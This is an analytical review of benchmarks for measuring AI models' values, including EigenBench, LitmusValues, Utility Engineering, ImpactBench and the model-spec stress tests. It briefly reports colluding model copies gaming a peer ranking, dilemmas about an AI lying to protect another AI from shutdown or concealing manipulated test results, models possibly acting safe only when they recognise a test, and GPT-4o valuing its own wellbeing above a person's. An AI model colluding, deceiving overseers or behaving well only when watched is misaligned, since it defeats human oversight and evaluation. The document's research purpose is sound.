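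4. The judge compares the answers again in the opposite order. If it now picks the other answer, EigenBench records a tie.

The reflections and the second comparison are meant to reduce the judges' bias towards whichever answer appears first or second. In a test of five small models, GPT-4.1 Nano picked the first answer regardless of content in 42% of cases without separate reflections and in 24% with them. Claude 3 Haiku picked the second regardless of content in 40% of cases without reflections and in 26% with them.

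Judges may also understand kindness differently. Asked about the friend's expense claims, one might think it kinder to protect his job and another kinder to protect the colleagues who could take the blame. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit would ignore this, because it gives each model a single strength. EigenBench instead gives each model j a list of numbers v_j, called its disposition, and each judge i a list u_i, called its lens, which represents how much weight the judge puts on each dimension. Multiplying the two lists term by term and adding the products gives u_i·v_j, the strength of model j in the eyes of judge i. The Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, which allows for ties, then makes the three possible verdicts on models j and k proportional to

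- j wins: exp(u_i·v_j)
- k wins: exp(u_i·v_k)
- tie: λ_i × exp((u_i·v_j + u_i·v_k) / 2)

where λ_i is the judge's tendency to declare ties. Suppose there are two dimensions, one model has the disposition (2, 1) and another has (1, 2). A judge with the lens (1, 0) sees strengths of 2 and 1. If its λ is 1, it picks the first model 51% of the time and the second 19%, and otherwise declares a tie. A judge with the lens (0, 1) does the reverse.

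The next step is to build a table called the trust matrix. Its entry T_ij is the chance that judge i would choose model j's answer as the best from the whole group's answers. With only two models, T_ij is model j's share of wins plus half the ties, so the first judge in the example gives the two models 66% and 34% of its trust.

### Weighting the judges by their own scores

EigenBench could average the judges' trust, but it uses a method called EigenTrust to give more weight to judges that score well themselves. Each model's score t_j has to satisfy

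t_j = sum over all judges i of t_i × T_ij

This looks circular, but when the scores must add up to 1 it has exactly one solution, which mathematicians call the left eigenvector of the matrix. Suppose model 1 gives 0.6 of its trust to itself and 0.4 to model 2, while model 2 gives 0.3 to model 1 and 0.7 to itself. Then

t₁ = 0.6 t₁ + 0.3 t₂

so 0.4 t₁ = 0.3 t₂, and the scores are 3/7 and 4/7. On EigenBench's scale, these are about 1473 and 1523 points. A plain average of the two judges would give 0.45 and 0.55, or about 1482 and 1517.

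Chang and colleagues describe a model's score as the share of time it would spend as judge if each judge handed that role to the model whose answer it most preferred.

In the two-model case, the ratio of the scores depends only on how much trust each model gives the other. If model 2 gave model 1 a trust of only 0.2, model 2's score would rise from 1523 to 1550 without any change in its answers. The published sampling procedure allows a model to judge its own answers, so a model that rates its own style higher has an advantage even though it isn't told who wrote each answer.

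The extra weight is based on the premise that a model whose behaviour fits a value better is also a better judge of that value. Chang and colleagues accept that this depends on the value, and think that kind models are probably better at recognising kindness but that plain-spoken models may be no better at recognising plain speech. Even for kindness, the premise is doubtful. A model that tells users what they want to hear may mistake flattery for kindness in other models' answers. If most of the group does this, the flatterers will score well and their judgments will then count for more.

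One EigenBench experiment suggests another problem. Chang and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Haiku to play 20 historical figures. The judges rated its Martin Luther King the kindest and its Lenin and Nietzsche the least kind. The judges' lenses ranged from secular figures, such as the physicist Richard Feynman, to religious ones, such as Pope Francis. If secular and religious judges read the same constitution differently, giving one side more weight changes which idea of kindness the score measures, and it is hard to see why that would make the score more accurate.

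In practice, the weights differ only moderately. In a ranking of eight models for kindness, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1551 points and Llama 4 Maverick last with 1435, so Gemini's judgments counted about twice as much as Llama's. An evaluator could test the premise by checking whether the models that score highest for kindness also make the judgments closest to people's.

### Comparing the scores with people's judgments

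Chang and colleagues collected human judgments from seven people, including some of the researchers. Each person used the eight kindness criteria to judge pairs of answers to about 50 scenarios. To compare two judges, the researchers added up the differences between the shares of trust the judges gave to each of the eight models, so 0 is a perfect match and 2 is the maximum distance. The average distance was 0.313 both between two people and between a person and a model. The researchers conclude that models approximate human judgments about as closely as people approximate one another's.

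The figure for people is too low, however, because it includes each person's distance from themselves, which is always zero. Leaving out those seven zeros raises it to about 0.366, so the models were closer to people than people were to each other. That does not necessarily mean the models judged well, because people disagreed about the answers and declared far more ties than the models did. A judge that trusted all eight models equally might therefore also have come close to most people, and the distance between people and such a judge would be a useful baseline.

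The models' ratings of their own kindness were a poor guide to their scores. Chang and colleagues asked the eight models to rate themselves from 1 to 7. Grok 4 gave itself 7 on every criterion but ranked sixth, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest marks and ranked third.

### Does a science test validate a kindness score?

Kindness has no answer key, so Chang and colleagues also tried the method on questions that have one. They used GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Fifteen models answered the questions and then judged one another's choices without seeing the key. The resulting ranking was close to the ranking by accuracy, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.77. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Here, 93 of the 105 pairs of models were in the right order. A random ranking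 would do this well about once in 200,000 tries.

The method was much better at separating strong models from weak ones than at ordering the strong ones. Eleven of the 12 misordered pairs were among the nine most accurate models, whose accuracy ranged from 57% to 84%. That is almost a third of all pairs among those nine. The method ranked Kimi K2, the third most accurate model, eighth.

The success on GPQA also has an explanation that does not apply to kindness. Agreement is a sign of accuracy on GPQA because models that know the right answer all choose the same option, while models that don't can spread their guesses over three wrong ones. With kindness, models may agree because they learned from similar text or went through similar training. Judge models, for instance, are far more lenient than people towards ethical refusals, so a group of them could agree that a refusal was kind when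 the person who received it thought otherwise.

GPQA is an easy case for EigenBench's premise as well. A model that can solve a physics problem can usually recognise the solution, so answering and judging are nearly the same skill. The test also omitted the constitution, the part of the method that defines the value. It supports EigenTrust, EigenBench's way of combining judgments, but it is very weak evidence that the judgments are about kindness. Even the support for EigenTrust is limited. The most trusted judge had only 1.6 times the weight of the least trusted, so a plain average would probably have produced much the same ranking.

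A test on a "loving" constitution is more relevant because the researchers knew in advance which models should do well. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1426, the lowest of six models. A version that other researchers had trained on the constitution scored 1573, and the original model scored 1579 when it was given the constitution as an instruction. The score thus responds to a deliberate change in a model's character. However, the two loving versions were also among the six judges, and many of the criteria describe tone, such as being warm, calm and patient, so a model could meet them by sounding loving.

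### What moves the scores

In the experiment with five models and five characters, Chang and colleagues attributed 79% of the variance in scores to the instruction to play a character. That figure includes all variation within each model, even where an instruction suited one model better than another, so the effect of the characters alone could be smaller. The instruction also applied when the models judged, so it changed the judges as well as the answers.

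The choice of scenarios matters too. Chang and colleagues scored five models for kindness on questions from AskReddit, opening messages from OpenAssistant (a collection of volunteers' conversations with chatbots), and the dilemmas written for LitmusValues.

| Model | AskReddit | OpenAssistant | LitmusValues dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1st (1567) | 1st (1568) | 1st (1543) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2nd (1530) | 3rd (1460) | 2nd (1538) |
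| GPT-4.1 | 3rd (1478) | 5th (1403) | 5th (1433) |
| Grok 4 | 4th (1468) | 2nd (1559) | 3rd (1493) |
| DeepSeek v3 | 5th (1419) | 4th (1448) | 4th (1468) |

The researchers call the scores relatively consistent, which is true of Gemini. But Grok 4 moved from fourth place to a close second, and GPT-4.1 fell from third to last. A company choosing the kindest model for its customers would need to test the models on questions like theirs.

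The wording of the constitution made less difference. Five models each wrote a conservatism constitution from the same ten principles by the American writer Russell Kirk. Across the five versions, the standard deviation of each model's score was at most 16 points, and no model did noticeably better under its own version. Yet six of the eight models in the main conservatism ranking were within 24 points of one another, so a change of this size could reorder them. All five versions were also based on Kirk, and a constitution based on another conservative thinker could differ far more.

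Adding models to the group can change the order of those already in it, as it can on other leaderboards. In a group of four, Grok 4 was second with 1501 points and GPT-4.1 was third with 1482. After two Claude models joined, GPT-4.1 moved ahead of Grok 4, with 1487 points to 1478. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 13 points higher with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku in the group than without it. This small change may be due to chance, or models from one company may give higher scores to each other's style.

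Chang and colleagues tested deliberate favouritism in an experiment named after the "greenbeard effect" in biology, in which carriers of a visible trait help others that have it. They told copies of GPT-4.1 Mini to include the word "plebeian" in every answer and to prefer any answer containing it, then added one to five of these colluders to a group of three honest models. The colluders' scores rose rapidly as more were added, while the honest models' scores hardly changed relative to one another. The colluders did not always follow their instructions, and the researchers expect that more obedient ones would dominate the ranking once they were a majority.

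Chang and colleagues describe a version in which a fixed part of every judge's trust comes from human judgments. This would limit the influence of colluding models, which could not take over the whole score however many there were.

### People's ratings of moral reasoning

Other researchers have asked people to judge moral quality directly. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages. For each pair, a philosophy student and GPT-4 had each explained why an act, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or was not wrong. The researchers picked the best student passages from a class of 68, but used GPT-4's first attempt each time.

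Participants did not know that a computer had written any of the passages, and only seven guessed. For each pair, they chose the better passage on each of ten qualities or said that they had no preference. The table gives the number of pairs in which the average participant chose GPT-4's passage, minus the number in which they chose the student's.

| Quality | GPT-4's lead over ten pairs |
|---|---|
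| More intelligent | 3.0 |
| More rational | 2.4 |
| Participant agrees more | 2.1 |
| More trustworthy | 1.5 |
| More virtuous | 1.2 |
| Fairer | 1.1 |
| A better person | 1.1 |
| More compassionate | 0.0 |

Aharoni and colleagues emphasise that GPT-4 won on almost every quality, but its lead was largest on intelligence and rationality, less than half as large on virtue, and absent on compassion. Participants seem to have been more impressed by the reasoning than by the writer's character. The acts discussed in the passages also limited what participants could judge. Nearly everyone thinks armed robbery is wrong, so a passage about it can stand out only by how well it explains why.

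Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) used a more demanding comparison than first-year students. Their paper, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, with no significant difference in nuance. In an earlier study by the same team, 501 Americans slightly preferred the moral explanations of the older GPT-3.5 to those of other participants.

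The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to treating such ratings as a measure of expertise. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, he points out that someone reading quickly may reject an answer that Appiah reached after long thought. Using expert raters would partly address this objection, and a later study recruited some.

### Is it the writing?

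In the study by Aharoni and colleagues, GPT-4's passages were about 25% longer than the students', and the researchers say style and content are hard to separate. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes GPT-4's advantage to style. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-4o used more moral and positive words than Appiah, which explained some but not all of its higher ratings.

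Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tried to remove the difference in style by giving GPT-4 an example of Appiah's writing to imitate. They used 20 dilemmas the column published after the model's release. In a pilot study, laypeople, business students and a panel of academics and clergy found GPT-4's advice and Appiah's about equally useful. When they had to choose, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this choice, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 75%.

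In the main experiment, with 642 participants, those who did not know the source chose GPT-4's advice 53.7% of the time. Those who saw the sources labelled chose the same text 46.8% of the time. GPT-4's lead without labels was narrow, whereas GPT-4o had a clear lead in the earlier study. This would be expected if style had produced part of the earlier lead, but the two studies also used different models, dilemmas and questions.

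In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) had participants read justifications written by people and by two early OpenAI models, davinci-002 and davinci-003. On dilemmas such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to save five others, participants agreed more with the models than with the people. The researchers then kept the dilemmas the same but changed the style of the AI's answers, using GPT-3.5 to make davinci-002's answers shorter and add typing errors. Among 77 new participants, the models' advantage on these dilemmas disappeared.

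This is weaker evidence for style than it looks, because the advantage had come mainly from davinci-003, and the lead of davinci-002, whose answers the researchers rewrote, had not been statistically significant to begin with. Length and typing errors also did not predict whether participants agreed with an answer. Some participants may have shared davinci-003's verdicts, since it endorsed sacrificing one person for several less often than people did, and participants tended to reject justifications that mentioned saving lives.

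The evidence suggests that style accounts for some of the AI's advantage, but not how much. In a cleaner experiment, an editor would write Appiah's advice and the AI's advice in both styles, and raters would judge all four combinations. Christian Terwiesch, who worked on the experiment with matched styles, told Scientific American that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that its advice is good. If so, even sincere ratings of moral quality partly measure how persuasive the adviser is.

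### Comparing outcomes instead of texts

Judges who see only the consequences of a decision cannot be swayed by the way a system describes it. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests autonomous systems such as rescue drones and power grids by having judges compare consequences in pairs. In one test, each scenario specifies where a power company installs small generators and how it sets them. A simulator turns each scenario into four numbers: how evenly the grid distributes voltage, how much the plan costs, how well it serves neglected areas and how well the grid withstands disruption.

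A judge then compares the numbers for two scenarios. One statistical model uses these choices to learn a score for each combination of outcomes, much as a Bradley–Terry fit would. Another learns which scenarios lead to which outcomes. SEED-SET picks the next pair by balancing three aims: learning more about the outcomes, learning about the judge's preferences, and finding scenarios that the judge rates highly. On the larger of two power grids, which had 40 settings, it found scenarios that fitted the criterion much better than those from a method that tried to learn preferences directly from the settings.

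Separating facts from values in this way spares a judge who cares about neglected areas from having to work out which plan would serve them. But in the main experiments the judge was GPT-4o, and its prompt specified exactly what to prefer. It had to choose the plan that served neglected areas better, or the cheaper plan if the difference was no more than 0.5, and ignore the other two numbers. The experiments show that SEED-SET can search efficiently for scenarios that satisfy a stated rule. Parashar and colleagues explicitly leave it to others to judge whether the rule is ethical.

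The researchers measured success with a simpler formula, the score for neglected areas minus half the cost, which can contradict the prompt. If one plan scores 0.6 higher on neglected areas but costs 2 units more, the formula ranks it lower even though it is the better plan according to the prompt. As a check, the researchers rated the scenarios by GPT-4o's own choices, and the trends roughly matched.

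A high score does not always mean a good outcome. In the test with a firefighting drone, the prompt told GPT-4o to prefer scenarios with more chemical damage and a greater risk of the fire spreading. That makes sense for finding dangerous cases to test, but a reader who took the score as a measure of the drone's ethics would rank the most harmful scenarios as the most ethical.

SEED-SET also assumes that people report their preferences truthfully, that those preferences stay fixed, and that the list of outcomes is complete. The kidney studies cast doubt on whether preferences stay fixed in difficult cases. The list of outcomes needs to be complete because a judge cannot object to a harm that the simulator doesn't measure.

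### Scoring against written criteria

Comparisons of texts or outcomes give only relative scores, so the model that EigenBench ranks as kindest might still be unkind. To find out whether a model meets a standard, an evaluator can check each answer against that standard separately.

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues judge answers against 809 criteria taken from 26 existing benchmarks. Each criterion describes an observable behaviour, such as helping a student reason towards a solution, and labels it desirable or undesirable (desirable, in this example). The researchers simulated 48,540 conversations with ten models, six per model for each criterion, and a judge model decided whether the behaviour occurred. In a sample of cases, the judge model matched the majority verdict of human experts 83.3% of the time (a kappa of 0.67).

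The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. On learning and skill development, they avoided the undesirable behaviours 16.3% of the time, and a ranking could not have shown these rates.

But a ranking built from such scores depends on how the evaluator weights them. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report that their ranking changed with the weighting, the benchmark, and the age of the simulated user. Suppose one model shows 75% of the desirable behaviours and avoids 45% of the undesirable ones, while another shows 65% and avoids 60%. With equal weights, the second model leads by 62.5 to 60. If showing desirable behaviours counts three times as much as avoiding undesirable ones, the first leads by 67.5 to about 64.

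An evaluator can set these weights without meaning to. If every criterion has the same weight, a benchmark with 100 criteria counts ten times as much as one with ten. Averaging the two kinds of behaviour equally would tend to let harm avoidance decide the ranking, because the ten models differed much more in avoiding harm (38.6 points between best and worst) than in being helpful (15.9 points). ImpactBench's public platform lets readers trace a total back to the individual criteria and transcripts, so a school choosing a tutor can look up the results on learning and disregard the overall ranking.

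## Making the model choose between values

When the model under test chooses between two courses of action, the result doesn't depend on a rater's taste, but the wording of the question, the order of the options and the lack of a third option can still affect it.

### The same dilemma in six forms

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) put 1,367 moral scenarios to 28 language models. About half were easy. In one, a driver can wait for a pedestrian or speed up and hit them. The rest were ambiguous, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother who is in constant pain and asks to die.

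Language models produce text, and the same model may answer the same question differently each time. The researchers therefore estimated the probability of each choice. They used three question styles: one asked for the letter A or B, one asked the model to repeat the action it preferred, and one asked it to compare the two actions. Using each style with the actions in both orders gave six forms. They collected five answers per form for the easy scenarios and ten for the ambiguous ones, then averaged:

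P(action) = (1/6) × sum over the six forms of the share of answers that choose the action

Most models chose the commonsense action in the easy scenarios and showed no clear preference in the ambiguous ones. Seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, still had a clear preference in most of the ambiguous scenarios, typically splitting their answers about 80 to 20. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also agreed closely with one another. For example, all four chose to refuse to help the mother die. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences produced this agreement, but all four are also large commercial models, and the survey could not separate the possible causes.

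An average of 50% can mean that a model is unsure every time, or that it is confident every time but changes its answer with the form of the question. The researchers measured both. Three small OpenAI models answered each form confidently but changed their answers between forms, depending on both the question style and the order of the actions.

The survey had no way to record refusals. Some commercial models declined to answer a few scenarios, so the researchers instructed the models not to reply that a language model cannot answer moral questions. They discarded invalid answers, and if a form produced no valid answer, they entered 50%. A model with a firm position against advising anyone on assisted suicide would therefore have looked undecided about the issue.

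### When a position looks like a value

Suppose an evaluator asks three models about the friend's expense claims. Option A, reporting him, counts as a win for honesty, and option B, saying nothing, counts as a win for loyalty. Each model picks A in 80 of 100 attempts. The evaluator then swaps the options, so that reporting him becomes B, and asks each model another 100 times.

| | Reports him when this is option A | Reports him when this is option B | Average | Picks option A overall |
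|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Model 2 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Model 3 | 80% | 40% | 60% | 70% |

When honesty is always listed first, all three models seem to put it 241 Elo points above loyalty. Combining results from both orders leaves Model 1's lead for honesty unchanged but removes Model 2's, because Model 2 favours whichever option comes first. Model 3 favours both honesty and the first option, so its lead for honesty shrinks to 70 points.

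As with human raters, the evaluator has to present each dilemma with its options in both orders, rather than just randomise the order, to tell whether a particular choice reflected a value or the option's place in the list.

Even after averaging, Model 2's 50% could mean either that it considers the two actions equally good or that its answer doesn't depend on the content of the question. To find out which, the evaluator could raise the amount the friend has stolen from $50 to $50,000. If Model 2 then chooses to report him in both orders, it was probably close to indifferent before. If it still chooses A in both orders, its answer probably doesn't depend on the content.

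### Ranking values from dilemmas

LitmusValues applies this kind of test to conflicts that an AI system might face at work. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started with 1,040 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model would protect another AI from being shut off by lying about that AI's intentions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded each question into ten detailed dilemmas, and the researchers randomly selected 3,000 of them. In one, an AI learns that another AI has manipulated its test results, but exposing the manipulation would halt clinical trials that are helping terminal patients.

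The values get their scores in four steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lists the values that support each action and assigns them to 16 classes, such as truthfulness, care and privacy. Chiu and colleagues based the classes on principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for their models.
2. The model under test picks an action.
3. The values behind that action score a win over the values behind the other. If the model reports the manipulated results, truthfulness beats protection.
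4. The wins over all the dilemmas produce an Elo score for each value.

Human annotators checked the labels for 150 dilemmas, rating how strongly each listed value supported its action on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.25. This check could not reveal values that Claude had left out. Values that tend to support the same actions also win and lose together, so their scores do not show which of them mattered. Similarly, if the honest answer is always longer, votes cannot show whether people preferred it for its honesty or its length.

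The flagship models all ranked privacy first or second, and put creativity, adaptability and learning near the bottom. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 placed care in their top three, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet placed it tenth and eleventh. In one dilemma, an AI that grades creative writing finds a coded cry for help in a student's essay, although its instructions cover only technique. Gemini and DeepSeek alerted a human, while GPT-4.1 and Claude did not.

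More reasoning made little difference to the rankings, and in most model families, neither did size. Whether a value concerned people or other AI systems mattered more. On average across ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher when it concerned people, and truthfulness ranked 3.8 places higher when it concerned AI systems.

Chiu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more. They asked about every pair of values in both orders and with five wordings, for a total of 1,200 questions. The stated rankings did not match the rankings from the dilemmas. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly but first in the dilemmas. The correlations between the two rankings were slightly negative (−0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude), but with only 16 values, correlations of this size are compatible with no relationship. In EigenBench, models'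 ratings of their own kindness poorly predicted their scores, which is another reason to distrust self-descriptions.

Part of the mismatch may come from the labels. A model asked directly to rank its values is given only the word "privacy", whereas in a dilemma "privacy" may mean not reading a patient's file without permission. The model could sensibly rank the word below "truthfulness" and still refuse to open the file.

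### Do the value scores predict risky behaviour?

Chiu and colleagues hope to use value rankings as an early warning of dangerous behaviour. They calculated a relative risk for each combination of value and behaviour:

relative risk = P(behaviour, when the value supports the chosen action) / P(behaviour, when it does not)

A figure below 1 means the behaviour is less common when the value is present, and a figure above 1 means it is more common. For power seeking, the figure was 0.22 with truthfulness and 2.89 with creativity. For deception, it was 1.69 with care, perhaps because caring for someone can involve a white lie.

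These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the same actions with both the values and the risky behaviours. It is unlikely to label an action both truthful and deceptive, whatever the model under test chooses. The relative risks therefore partly reflect how the dilemmas were written.

The researchers' comparison with HarmBench avoids this problem. HarmBench is a separate test of whether models resist attempts to get help with misuse such as cybercrime or bioweapons. Across 28 models, those that ranked privacy or truthfulness higher tended to be safer (correlations of 0.51 and 0.43, respectively). Models that ranked care or sustainability higher tended to be less safe (−0.48 and −0.55).

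Six of the 16 values had a statistically significant correlation, compared with about one expected by chance. But after a standard correction for testing 16 values, only sustainability would remain significant, and only narrowly. Several of the 28 models also come from the same families, so they are not independent cases. Safety training may well have taught some models both to protect privacy and to refuse harmful requests, in which case the value scores would add little to what a developer already knows. A stronger test would use the value scores to predict which of several similarly trained models will misbehave.

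Chiu and colleagues prefer dilemmas to questionnaires partly because advanced models may misrepresent their values. But a dilemma that opens with "You are an AI system" and offers a chance to deceive overseers looks a lot like a safety test. A model that recognised the test could choose the safe action for that reason alone. Their results do not show how often this happened.

### From choices to a utility function

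In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between states of the world. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. In each question, the researchers described two outcomes and told the model to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and combined the answers from both orders of the outcomes.

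They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome (how much the model values it) as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

P(x beats y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the standard bell curve. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this one gives each outcome its own variance as well as its own mean. If two means are 1 unit apart and both variances are 1, the outcome with the higher mean is preferred 76% of the time. If both variances are 4, it is preferred only 64% of the time.

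Larger models passed several tests of coherence:

- Their choices rarely formed cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Fewer than 1% of triples were cyclic for the largest models, compared with 25% for coin flips.
- The fitted utilities predicted choices that the researchers had held back.
- The utility of a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, was close to the average utility of its possible results.
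- A simple statistical model could predict the utilities from the language model's internal activity.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have value systems in a meaningful sense. The tests show that the models' choices are orderly, but orderly choices need not express values. If a model knew the sizes of cities and was repeatedly asked which of two was larger, its answers would also avoid cycles and fit a single scale. A model could also rank outcomes by how most people would rank them, without itself valuing one outcome over another.

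### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely noticed results concern how models trade one group's lives against another's. Mazeika and colleagues had models compare outcomes with different numbers of people from different groups, and fitted a curve for each group X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

Here N is the number of people, a_X measures how much the number matters, and b_X measures how much the group matters. Setting two groups' curves equal gives the exchange rate between them. By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American by the same measure. The researchers note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly.

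A tenfold exchange rate sounds like a strong prejudice, but a slight one can produce it. If two groups have the same a, the exchange rate is

exp((b_1 − b_2) / a)

Suppose a is 0.2 and the difference in b is 0.46. The rate is then exp(0.46/0.2), or about 10. But if every variance is 1, the model would save one person from the favoured group over one from the other only 63% of the time. The rate is high because the model hardly responds to numbers. When a is 0.2, saving ten times as many lives adds only 0.46 units of utility. If a were 1, the same difference in b would give a rate of about 1.6. Readers need the actual values for GPT-4o, which may differ from these, to tell whether a high rate reflects strong prejudice or indifference to numbers.

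Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their results depended on how the questions were presented. They translated the questions into seven languages, added typing errors, changed the labels and wording, and placed the questions after long stretches of computer code. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. This is good evidence that the overall ranking is stable, but weaker evidence that the exchange rates are, because a correlation across very different outcomes can stay high even if a few similar ones change order.

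### When the model may say "neither"

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated part of this work but let the model say it was indifferent. It reports that the main findings did not replicate. A model that leans towards one of two nationalities when it has to choose may therefore treat them equally when it can say it is indifferent.

Their other experiments used survey questions that people in 15 countries had already answered. Just reversing the answer scale, or asking for a number instead of its label, significantly changed the answers of all five models tested. The changes were often larger than the typical difference between countries, so a model might seem closer to Japanese or to Nigerian opinion depending on which end of the scale came first.

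Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They found that large models sometimes picked the same letter whichever order the options came in, and argued that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has no other way to. In their example, GPT-4o had to choose between a car and a sum of money. It always took the car over $1,000 and always took $10,000 over the car, but at $3,000 it chose A in both orders. Across many models, treating such cases as 50–50 also made the fitted utilities predict other choices better.

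This is a convincing defence of averaging over both orders, but it does not fully answer Khan and colleagues. Averaging identifies indifference only when the model defaults to one letter. A model that is indifferent between two lives but, when forced to choose, names the Japanese person 63% of the time in both orders would still appear to have a preference.

Which answer better represents the model's values depends partly on what the evaluator wants to know. The forced choice is relevant to a system that has to send the only ambulance to one of two people. A chatbot that gives advice can usually say "they matter equally", and a test without that option excludes the answer most people would want. But developers may have trained models to say that all lives are equal, so the option could conceal a bias that affects less obvious decisions. Testing those decisions directly would help to show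 whether such a bias exists.

Coherence in one format also does not guarantee coherence across formats. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate how much a person would pay for various items. Someone who would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another should be indifferent between the first item and the second plus $20. The models' estimates were not consistent in this way, and no single utility function could reproduce them. These were judgments about other people's preferences, so they do not contradict the results of Mazeika and colleagues, but they show that a model can give orderly answers to one type of question without using a single scale for all types.

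### Choosing between named values

*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (Lee, 2026) uses options that name the values themselves. The study collected 366,120 forced choices from eight models in March and April 2026. Lee uses "Authority Stack" to mean a model's priorities among values, types of evidence and sources of information. Only 113,400 of the main responses concern values, with the same number for each of the other two topics.

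The values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose list of ten includes universalism (concern for all people and nature), security, power and hedonism. Lee combined the 45 possible pairs of values with seven professional fields, three levels of severity and three time limits. Five times for each combination, the model wrote its own dilemma and chose one of the two values.

Four models chose universalism most often and four chose security. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked universalism in 92% of the dilemmas that included it, and GPT-5 Nano picked security in 97%. In dilemmas about defence and national security, six of the eight models chose security most often. The models differed most on power in that field. Grok 4.1 Fast chose it 66% of the time when it was an option, and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it 12% of the time.

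Letting models write their own dilemmas avoids the risk that a human author will make one side more sympathetic. But each model then faced a different test, and Lee acknowledges that a model may write a dilemma that favours the value it already prefers. A model could also choose between the value descriptions without giving much weight to its dilemma, because "protection for welfare of all people and nature" sounds nobler than "pleasure and sensuous gratification". The results would then be closer to the stated preferences in LitmusValues, which did not match the models' choices in dilemmas.

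When Lee repeated identical prompts three to four weeks later, models made the same choice 92% to 99% of the time. But all five versions of a dilemma produced the same choice in only 57% to 69% of cases, which is the rate expected if each version had about a 90% to 93% chance of producing the model's usual choice. Models' choices therefore depend on the details of a dilemma, as people's do in close cases.

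Lee also reports that at least three of the five choices agreed in 100% of cases, and treats this as confirmation that models have genuine preferences, but any five choices between two options include at least three that agree. A better measure is how often all five match. Random choices would do so only 6% of the time, and by this measure the models' choices are far from random. Lee founded and runs the organisation that conducts the tests, and it does not release the scenario texts or scoring algorithms, so the results are hard for others to check.

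### Value conflicts in ordinary requests

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere let models answer in their own words. Three AI models wrote more than 300,000 user requests that each set two values against each other. The values came from a list of 3,307 that earlier research had found in real conversations with Claude. In one request, the user asks for a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats.

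Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible strategies from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and an automated step placed each answer on the scale. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most models diverged on more than 70,000.

Zhang and colleagues then had Claude 4 Opus name the values that set each model's answers apart. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. These differences come from requests chosen because models disagreed about them, so the models are probably more alike on everyday requests. Claude 4 Opus may also identify some values more readily than another company's model would.

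Disagreement can also mean that developers' instructions are unclear. In the study, three judge models checked five OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's Model Spec.

| 1,000 requests drawn from | All five models comply | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Requests with high disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Requests with high disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

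The first column is unsurprising, since very different answers are unlikely to all comply. The second is more informative, because if five different approaches all break the rules, the rules may conflict. For example, assuming good intentions may require a model to give information that a safety rule forbids. The judge models agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.42), and they often disagreed because they interpreted the same rule differently. In such cases, a model's choice may reflect how it interprets its instructions more than how it ranks two values.

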